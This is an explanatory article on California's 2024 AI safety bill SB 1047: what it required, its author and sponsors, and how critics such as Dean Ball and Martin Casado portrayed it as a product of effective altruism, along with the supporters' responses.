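# How opponents of California's SB 1047 portrayed it as an effective-altruist bill

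## The bill, its sponsors and effective altruism

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large AI models. It would have required the companies that build the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Much of the public argument was about the cost of complying, the effect on models that developers release for anyone to download, and whether Congress rather than a state should act. But some opponents also said that the bill should be distrusted because it came from effective altruism, a movement some of whose members give priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

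### What the bill required

The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put duties on anyone who trained a "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, traces the computing figure to President Biden's executive order on AI. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) if the extra work took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the computing thresholds, and the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. In June 2024 a legislative staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), described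 the models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The duties all related to what the bill called "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The list left out discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, the subjects of much other state legislation on AI, and matched the part of AI policy that effective altruists care about most.

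A company that planned to train a covered model would have had to do three main things before it started:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build the capability to shut down promptly the training run, the model and any derivatives under its own control;
- write, follow and publish (with redactions) a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown.

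The words "under its own control" were a response to a complaint from developers of open models, who feared they would have to build a kill switch into software that other people had already downloaded. The shutdown requirement did not apply to those copies.

Before releasing a model, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From January 1, 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual compliance statement, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill did not require a licence or any other state approval before release.

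The bill also barred developers from preventing employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a breach of the rules or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punishing them for it. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explains that existing law mostly protected people who reported violations of law, so an employee who saw something dangerous but legal had little protection.

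The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. The heaviest civil penalties applied only if a violation led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30 percent. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

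The bill's other provisions are less important to the dispute over effective altruism. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds. The state would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if a later budget funded it.

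### Author and sponsors

In California, the *author* of a bill is the legislator who introduces it and carries it through. A *sponsor* is an outside group, such as an advocacy group, a union or a trade association, that helps develop and promote the bill but has no vote. This usage confuses people who know Congress, where the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill. The role is public, and the June committee analysis listed SB 1047's three sponsors on its second page.

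The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, the city at the centre of the AI industry. According to The Markup, Wiener said that his office had begun listening to people in the tech community in the fall of 2023, before there was a bill. The three sponsors had rather different reasons for backing it. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a Senate committee analysis that includes a statement from each.

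The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its case for SB 1047 rested on the same concern. It cited warnings from scientists and an independent testing group's view that people could no longer assume the next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe.

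The Markup describes Encode Justice as a nonprofit that brings young people into the fight against AI harms. In its statement on SB 1047, the group focused on testing, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, and stressed that small startups and academic users would face no new burden.

Economic Security Project Action, listed in some legislative papers as Economic Security California Action, made an argument about market power that did not mention extinction. It complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, and it wanted cloud companies and model developers to publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others. The bill included the pricing rules in June, but the final text did not.

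### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that it took off in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. A typical effective altruist would compare charities by the good each does per dollar and give to the best one, even if it helped people on another continent.

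An argument about numbers led some effective altruists from causes such as malaria to AI. If future people matter as much as people alive today, and there may be vastly more of them, then the harm of an event that ended humanity would go far beyond the lives lost at the time. Even a small cut in its probability might outweigh a large and certain benefit now. Effective altruists who reason this way are called longtermists. They give special weight to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them think that advanced AI is a leading source of it. Other effective altruists still put global health or animals first. Worry about AI does not depend on longtermism, because anyone who thinks that a catastrophe could come within a few decades has reason enough to want to prevent it.

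Most of the money at issue came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with close links to effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its funds. Groups linked to the movement have for years funded research meant to keep AI systems under human control. Open Philanthropy has funded critics of the industry, but Scribner also mentions a reported gift of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The grantmaker also funded CAIS, and Goldman (2024) pointed out that tie in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* while the bill was before the Assembly.

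By 2024, the label "effective altruist" was damaging. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been the movement's leading representative, was convicted of fraud a few months before SB 1047 was introduced. The label can also mean different things. A person can call themselves an effective altruist, but an organisation is usually called "EA-linked" because of its donors, its staff or its choice of problems, and it may have some of these links without the others. According to Scribner, *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among the early employees and funders of the AI company Anthropic, yet neither of the siblings who run it, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

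### From introduction to veto

The bill went from introduction to veto in less than eight months. The committee counts below come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The Senate's floor count also appears in the June committee analysis, and the Assembly's comes from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the chamber's official record.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
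| February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| August 28 | Assembly passes an amended version | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate gives final approval | |
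| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to its journal. Some accounts give a different count, such as Ghaffary (2024), which reported 41 to 9 on the evening of the vote. That was probably the tally when the roll first closed, since Assembly members can add their votes later in the day if this doesn't change the outcome.

Opposition to the bill grew from one no vote in the Senate in May to sixteen in the Assembly three months later. Between the votes, Google, Meta, OpenAI, several venture capital firms and some well-known researchers came out against it, while other equally prominent researchers endorsed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, and it did not become law. In his veto message, printed in full in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by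 how people used them.

### The argument in three parts

That summer, opponents of the bill began using the movement's name against it. Goldman reports that Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill.

The *effective-altruism argument* is that SB 1047 deserved distrust because people and money from the effective altruism movement supported it. This argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

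One claim is that the bill's ideas, and perhaps its wording, came from people in the effective altruism movement, and so it reflected their priorities more than those of Californians at large. The evidence for or against this is in the drafting history, which includes what the sponsors proposed, what Wiener's office accepted, and what other people later changed. If the claim is true, it could explain why the bill dealt with mass casualties and left out discrimination, but it would not settle whether the bill was a bad one.

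Opponents claimed that Open Philanthropy and a few like-minded donors paid for the advocacy, making a small circle of funders look like a broad coalition. Grant records and the list of supporters can help test this claim. It is strongest against CAIS, and would need separate evidence for a labour union or a sponsor mainly interested in cloud prices.

Hendrycks had helped to found Gray Swan, an AI safety company that might have found customers among the developers that SB 1047 would have regulated. The allegation is that he had a conflict of interest, since his private stake could influence, or reasonably appear to influence, his public role. Assessing it requires knowing the dates, the shareholdings and what the company sold. Because the allegation concerns one man at one of the three sponsors, neither accepting nor rejecting it settles how much the bill owed to effective altruism.

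## The critics' case: a bill from a small, well-funded movement

Garry Tan dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Goldman reports that the list included organisations that had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tan did not say what was wrong with Tallinn's money or with the bill. He could dismiss the list this way because many of his readers already distrusted effective altruism, though a few years earlier the remark would have puzzled most people in the technology industry.

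### Why the label was costly by 2024

Sam Bankman-Fried did the most damage to the movement. He had said he went into finance to earn money for charity, and in 2022 his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, promised large sums to projects on AI and pandemics. FTX collapsed that November with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. He was convicted of fraud a year later and sentenced to 25 years in prison on March 28, 2024, five days before SB 1047's first committee vote. The scandal hurt the movement's finances and cast doubt on its ideas. Someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake and decides by adding up expected benefits could conclude that a lie or a theft is worth it. Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud and rejected that reasoning, but critics now had a reason to doubt what people in the movement said about their aims.

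On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. Although the directors had not given AI risk as their reason, many investors and founders took the episode as a warning of what people from this movement would do with a vote on a company's future.

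The reporting most relevant to SB 1047 was about money in Washington. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million since 2019 to the Georgetown think tank where Toner worked, more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation, and $5.2 million to CAIS.

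Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing or placing them. Horizon's director said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity. The reporters established who paid whom and where the fellows worked, but did not show that any fellow had changed the text of a bill.

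Two academics in the story, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased and unreliable AI systems already in use. They also thought that a licensing regime would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation. Following up on the story in Fortune's AI newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", while the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called it a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. So by the time Wiener introduced SB 1047, a reader on the left could see effective altruism as a front for the big AI companies, a reader on the right as a front for liberal donors, and a startup founder as the movement that had nearly destroyed OpenAI.

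Politico's story, the Bankman-Fried verdict and Altman's dismissal all came within five weeks, in the same autumn that Wiener's office began consulting people about AI.

### Ball's essay: the only ones who showed up

The fullest statement of the argument is *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an August 2024 essay by Dean Ball for the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires. Ball was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* introduced him as a prominent critic of the bill. He asks why Wiener, who hoped to represent San Francisco in Congress, was alienating the city's most important industry for the sake of a small group of advocates. Ball attributes this to the movement's long influence over Wiener and to California legislators' habit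 of acting as regulators for the whole country.

In Ball's account, officials agreed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that they had to do something about AI, but had little idea what. Nearly all the groups with proposals ready, he writes, were led by "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe from AI, and drew much of their staff and money from effective altruism. They had neutral names, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety. Legislators turned to them "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". Ball sees their influence in the computing threshold that SB 1047 copied from President Biden's executive order.

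A movement had spent years preparing for a question that few others took seriously, and then the question became urgent. This part of the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. The opponents' newsletter From the New World makes the same point, describing a "political vacuum" in which academics and companies had little reason to lobby on AI before SB 1047. On the other side, Horizon's director partly agreed, telling Politico that government offices should have their own technical staff and that he looked forward to a day when programmes like his were unnecessary.

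In Washington, according to Ball, lawmakers soon heard from a wider range of people. From the fall of 2023, Schumer held a series of "Insight Forums" that more than 150 people attended. They included Max Tegmark of MIT, who warns of extinction, and Andrew Ng of Stanford, who thinks such fears are misplaced, along with startup founders, investors, unions and the NAACP. In May 2024 the Senate's working group published a report that largely advised against rushing into heavy rules for AI models. Ball concludes that the process had worked. Sacramento, which he calls an "ideological monoculture" under one-party rule, had no equivalent, and Wiener turned to Hendrycks and CAIS.

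The contrast is the most original part of the essay, but Politico's reporting complicates it. Horizon fellows worked for all three of Schumer's lieutenants on AI, and photographs from the September forum show at least two fellows in the room. If the senators still came out against hasty regulation, the movement's money and staff were not enough to decide the result. That fits Ball's view that competition between experts protects legislators much better than it fits the idea that whoever pays for the advisers gets the policy. Ball also judges the process by a result he liked, and a supporter of regulation could conclude that the same forums were 150 people talking until Congress lost interest.

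Ball charges that CAIS, which had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, wrote the bill "in all but name". He quotes Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at CAIS's lobbying arm, as saying that CAIS set up the arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. CAIS undoubtedly had some part in the work. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own roots in effective altruism, introduced Calvin to its listeners as someone who had "helped shape" the bill. That does not establish how much of the text came from CAIS.

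Ball then traces the relationship back to housing. Wiener has long championed the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more homes. Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder and had given it about $5 million. Of that, $500,000 had gone to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that Newsom signed in 2021. Ball therefore finds it "not surprising" that Wiener and effective altruists agree about AI.

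That inference is less certain than the facts it rests on. The grants went to a group that shared Wiener's views on housing, so he and the funder had allies in common. Those shared allies could well have made it easier for someone from CAIS to get a meeting, but they don't show that he took his opinions on AI from the people who had helped him on zoning.

Finally, Ball says the movement's proposals amount to a request to be put in charge of AI development and AI chips. He describes its members as people who have worried about AI for decades and have built a network of nonprofits and websites in which they mostly hear each other. He borrows the phrase "structurally power-seeking" from an OpenAI employee, who had used it to describe the community on LessWrong, a forum popular with effective altruists. People who help write a law are also well placed to get jobs enforcing it, and Ball cites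 Hendrycks's startup as another possible conflict of interest.

Critics used the bill's origin to predict its effects. CAIS had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. Ball says many effective altruists regard powerful open models as an existential threat and would rather see AI controlled by one laboratory or the government. He expects that if officials with those views wrote the guidance under SB 1047, developers of open models would find it impossible to follow. On this argument, even a legislator who thought the text moderate would need to consider who would interpret it.

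### Casado, Krishnan and the bootleggers

Martin Casado told a longer history on *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast episode released just after the Assembly vote. Sriram Krishnan, his colleague at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, hosted the show with Aarthi Ramamurthy. (Ball and Krishnan both later advised the Trump administration on AI.) When Ramamurthy asks who is funding the push for AI safety laws, Casado answers that it is a classic case of "Baptists and bootleggers".

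The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 to explain why some regulations are so durable. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could take the bootleggers' money and justify the ban with the Baptists' moral reasons, which helped the law survive. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Casado's firm, had applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors.

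Casado traces the Baptists' fears to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about how a machine far more intelligent than humans might escape their control. Casado says he loves the book, but he describes it as a thought experiment about a "platonic ideal of AI" that has nothing to do with any particular system. For years, in his telling, the worry was a kind of hobby for rich, clever people. Then OpenAI began to get impressive results, and people applied Bostrom's fears to real products that worked quite differently. Donors such as Moskovitz, Tallinn, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and, to some extent, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave large sums. Casado says some of this money reached the organisation behind SB 1047, which says on its website that its purpose is to protect humanity from existential risk.

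The dates support the first part of this. Bostrom's book came out three years before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and eight years before ChatGPT. But we can't tell from the age of a worry whether it was prescient or irrelevant. Casado's single "funding apparatus" also groups donors who did not necessarily act together. In Politico's story, Venkatasubramanian had treated Schmidt's network in Washington as a separate one that Open Philanthropy was copying.

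Casado accepts that the Baptists are sincere ("I think they really believe"), but says they think they know better than everyone else. He has more trouble identifying a bootlegger, which in Yandle's model is a business that profits from the rule and works for it in the background. He names Wiener, whom he had admired for his work on housing and LGBTQ issues, and calls the bill "a political gambit by one person", but a politician who wants attention doesn't fit Yandle's definition.

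Later in the conversation, Casado makes an argument that fits the model better. He says Anthropic spends heavily on safety, so if courts measured every developer against best practice, Anthropic would in effect set the standard, which would be "good for Anthropic, but bad for the rest of us". But Anthropic had asked for large changes to the bill before offering what Casado himself called a "very lukewarm" response, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which makes it harder to argue that the bill favored the large AI companies.

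Krishnan made the cultural version of the argument. He compared SB 1047 to the horrors in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which reach into our world from another one, and called it "a projection of a lot of the EA versus optimism debates". In his view, arguments that had gone on for years on LessWrong and among AI safety researchers had suddenly become a California bill. Later in the episode, he said a "minor extremist school of thought" could almost become law because it had persuaded one powerful person.

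The phrase "EA versus optimism" also leaves no place for someone who is hopeful about AI and still wants large developers to test their models. Yet Krishnan was a fair questioner. He said at the start that he disliked the bill, but he pressed Casado on why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, supported it. Casado replied that both were Canadian academics with no experience of technology policy, who would not have to live with the results. This reason for distrust concerns accountability rather than donors, and it would apply equally to a foreign critic of the bill.

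### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly attacked the bill on social media, mostly for the effects he thought it would have. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes him asking in June whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". LeCun argued that Meta would survive but startups, which depend on open models, would "just die". He added, "Seems pretty apocalyptic to me."

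LeCun came closest to the effective-altruism argument in a line that opens The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*. The line, apparently his, blames the regulation of AI research on "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks". In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. VentureBeat reports that LeCun attributed their "distorted view" of AI to inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

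None of these remarks mentions effective altruism or its donors. LeCun argues that the supporters are wrong about the technology, and he refers to the small circle of think tanks only to explain how the error spread. His argument is stronger than Tan's because it depends on a claim about what AI systems can do, which evidence can support or refute regardless of anyone's opinion of Open Philanthropy.

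### Facts and guesses about motive

A patient person could check much of the critics' case. Some claims are specific enough to look up. Others, such as the charge in another post on From the New World that CAIS was "SBF-funded", mean little without an amount and a date.

| Claim | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators heard mainly from EA-funded groups | Ball | Office calendars and witness lists |
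| CAIS drafted the bill "in all but name" | Ball | Early drafts, and accounts from Wiener's staff and the sponsors |
| CAIS had nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy | Ball | Grant records |
| Bankman-Fried funded CAIS | From the New World | FTX grant lists and bankruptcy filings |
| Almost everyone outside the movement opposed the bill | Ball | Registered positions, open letters and polls |
| The bill was "kept pretty secret until pretty late" | Casado, on Krishnan's podcast | The legislative calendar |

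The claim of secrecy is wrong, because two Senate committees had voted on the bill by the end of April. It would be fairer to say that few people in the industry were watching. Casado supports his claim that opposition was nearly universal by saying that every founder he had spoken to was against the bill, but founders who talk to a partner at Andreessen Horowitz about SB 1047 are not a random sample.

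Claims about motive are harder to test, and the critics disagree about them. Ball thinks Wiener sincerely sees regulating technology as his duty and heard what he wanted to hear from the AI safety community. Casado sees a political gambit. But Ball started from the premise that the bill was losing Wiener support he would need, which makes a gambit the less likely explanation.

Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, went furthest. After listening to Hendrycks for several hours, he wrote on X that he found Hendrycks charming and "incredibly dangerous", and accused him of knowingly misleading people by saying that the bill protected open models. In support, Jeffries cited Hendrycks's belief that the chance of catastrophe from AI was 80 percent. That belief, which was public, gave Hendrycks a reason to want strict rules, but anyone could judge from the bill's wording whether it protected open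 models, regardless of what he believed.

There is better evidence that some advocates privately want more than they ask for in public. *From the New World* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, as saying that many people at other groups agree with it but give "the watered-down version of the message" in public. If that is true, a modest bill might be a first step towards stricter rules. But the remark does not identify anyone who worked on SB 1047. Advocates of every kind also ask for less than they want, usually because they think it is all they can get.

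### When a bill's origin is a fair reason to look harder

A bill's origin can be evidence about its merits, although a bad source can produce a good bill. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. Origin is especially useful as evidence to someone who has to decide without checking everything, as most legislators do with a technical bill. They could read what SB 1047 required, but they could not easily judge how likely an AI model was to help someone build a biological weapon. They had to trust other people's word on that, so it was sensible to ask who those people were and who paid them.

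Endorsements from groups that share a funder can be weaker evidence than endorsements from independent groups. Suppose a legislator thinks an expert group is three times as likely to endorse a good AI bill as a bad one. Five endorsements from groups that decided independently would multiply the odds that the bill is good by 3⁵, or 243. If all five groups followed the same funder's view, their endorsements together would multiply the odds by only 3. Real groups fall somewhere in between. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. If he was right, their support was stronger evidence than the critics allowed. The same reasoning applies to opponents who share an investor. Casado said that he worked with private companies that would be making training runs of around $100 million, so he too had a stake.

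Disclosure also matters. The former congressman David Skaggs, a longtime chair of the board that oversees House ethics investigations, objected in Politico's story that Horizon obscured where its fellows' money came from. In Sacramento, CAIS's sponsorship of the bill was on the public record, but a legislator who saw its name in a committee analysis would not have learned there who funded it.

Judging a proposal by its source makes the most sense early, when few people have read it and the source is one of the best clues to its contents. By August 2024, lawyers, companies and researchers had gone through SB 1047 line by line, and someone who wanted to know what it would do to open models could consult them and the text. Since people could read each clause for themselves, knowing that effective altruists had helped to write it added little.

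It added more where the text left room for judgement, as in the standard of "reasonable care" and the new board's say over the thresholds. No reader in 2024 could know how the people applying those rules would use their discretion, and Ball was right that the small world of AI safety was a likely source of those people. So a legislator had good reason to ask who would choose the board and what its members believed.

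## The supporters' case: the label did not describe the coalition or answer the bill

Some supporters of SB 1047 said the bill's merits did not depend on who had proposed it. Others said the critics had described its backers wrongly, and pointed to support from an actors' union, Elon Musk and legislators of both parties. Many also questioned the opponents' motives in return, since the investors and companies fighting the bill had a financial stake in the result.

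### Reading the bill without its author

Judging a proposal by its origin is a fallacy. If the California Chamber of Commerce had sent Wiener the same text that he introduced, developers would have had to run the same tests and pay the same auditors, and the tests would have caught the same dangerous models. The bill would have had the same merits and flaws, so "effective altruists wrote it" could not be a sufficient reason to vote no.

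Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that an AI might wake up and kill everyone. He mentioned more ordinary disasters, such as hackers or foreign states using AI to take down infrastructure or design a biological weapon. Casado had traced the bill to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but a legislator who had never heard of Bostrom could vote for it out of concern for the power grid.

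Wiener put himself in that group. "I'm not a doomer in any respect," he told Piper (2024) in an interview for a Vox newsletter. He had rejected both a licence requirement and strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. He complained that some critics called the dangers science fiction and the people worried about them a cult, then said they could not possibly accept liability if the dangers came true. He had a point, though a company can think a disaster very unlikely and still object to paying for audits and lawyers.

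Calvin came close to stating the limit of the logical objection. In *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that parts of the opposition worried less about the bill than about what might follow it, and saw the bill as "the first step to shutting down AI development". Quoting the bill can't answer that fear, because it is a prediction about what the bill's supporters would do next, and their beliefs are evidence about that.

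Supporters spent much of the summer naming the famous people on their side. If they had insisted too strongly that it doesn't matter who proposed a bill, they would also have lost one of their own best arguments, since it would then be hard to see why Geoffrey Hinton's endorsement should matter.

### Who was in the coalition

The frankest account of the movement's part in the bill comes from an insider, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He published it after the veto and relied mostly on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill. He recalls that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car and heard months later that the senator had taken it to heart. Alexander says the bill owed "much of its specifics and support" to its three sponsors, and he jokes about "our conspiracy".

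Alexander says Economic Security Project Action was not part of the conspiracy. He calls it a "generic progressive nonprofit" that came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and says that someone apparently made a deal to combine "their wish list" with "ours". By writing "ours", he concedes that part of the bill came from his own side's wish list. The concession is more persuasive from him than it would be from Ball, because Alexander wanted the bill to pass.

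He describes the third sponsor, Encode Justice, as teenagers who decided that the world needed to hear from the young about AI. He writes as an admiring outsider, but doesn't say who paid for their work. Wiener, Encode Justice founder Sneha Revanur, and Economic Security California director Teri Olle all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes than on human extinction. Olle's main question was who should set the safety standards for AI. She said that the few people then making those decisions could "fit in a minivan".

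Hinton and Bengio, the best-known scientists who supported the bill, share effective altruists' worry about AI, but they made their names through research on neural networks, not through the movement. They won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, jointly with LeCun, who opposed the bill.

Musk endorsed the bill on August 26. Fortune (2024) quotes him as calling it "a tough call" and saying that California "should probably pass" the bill, since he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. His company xAI was building large models, and he had publicly insulted Wiener a month before, so neither a wish to avoid regulation nor friendship explains the endorsement. But he had been in contact with the sponsors' side. Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, and Lovely reported in The American Prospect that he and Musk had discussed the bill a few days before the endorsement.

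SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, and in September more than 125 entertainers signed an open letter supporting it. Government Technology lists J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal among them. Another signatory, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is married to the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley and is, according to Alexander, a long-time effective altruist. Alexander thought the union's letter was mostly about studios copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited the actors, that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether, and that they would favour anything that "hurts AI".

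If Ball was right that the actors would endorse almost any restriction on AI, they were not a front for effective altruism. But legislators could learn little about the bill's merits from their support, because the actors would probably have endorsed a bad bill too.

The staff of AI companies knew more about the subject. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the September statement that LeCun attributed to inexperience. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so many of the signatories were contradicting their current or former employers. Some may well have belonged to the effective-altruist movement, given the ties to it that *Time* found among Anthropic's early employees.

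Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, had both kinds of reason. He believed that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. He also told CalMatters that he had seen a breach of OpenAI's safety rules in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He thought that the bill's whistleblower protections would have covered an employee who reported such a breach, or that the company might have been more careful in the first place.

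Other supporters were further removed from effective altruism. ParentsTogether Action (2024) described AI as another danger, like social media and gun violence, that families would have to deal with after the damage was done. The National Organization for Women and the software company Notion also supported the bill.

The American Prospect counted at least two Republicans among the first Assembly members to vote yes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the final Senate vote, 29 to 9, as bipartisan. The bill's opponents included eight Democratic members of Congress from California and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, so a politician's party did not reliably predict their position. Ball had claimed only that the legislators took advice from effective altruists, not that they were effective altruists themselves, and a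 roll call can't show where they got their advice.

Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, an investor's letter to Wiener, disputed the breadth of the support, saying that the sponsors had "cherry-picked views from the people they've funded". That may have been a fair complaint about some of the AI safety groups on the list, but it doesn't fit Musk or an actors' union.

The critics have a better reply, which is that these endorsements came late. Musk, the company employees, the parents' group and the entertainers all spoke up between late August and late September, when the text was final or nearly so. Their support shows that many people outside the movement wanted the bill to become law, but not who shaped it a year earlier.

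### Anthropic's qualified approval

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify as a supporter or an opponent. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that such regulation was premature, as Goldman reported. In July the company offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it substantially. It wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, by holding a developer liable if its safety plan had fallen short, instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Wiener accepted many of the changes and rejected others.

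On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". The company liked the requirement to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, since no existing law stopped developers from making misleading statements about their plans. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and worried that binding state rules for auditors might shift the focus of audits away from safety. It also thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the whistleblower protections were open to abuse.

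Alexander writes that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support", which overstates the company's position. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill.

Anthropic's links to effective altruism come from its early employees and funders, not from any declared allegiance by the Amodei siblings, and the August letter does not mention the movement.

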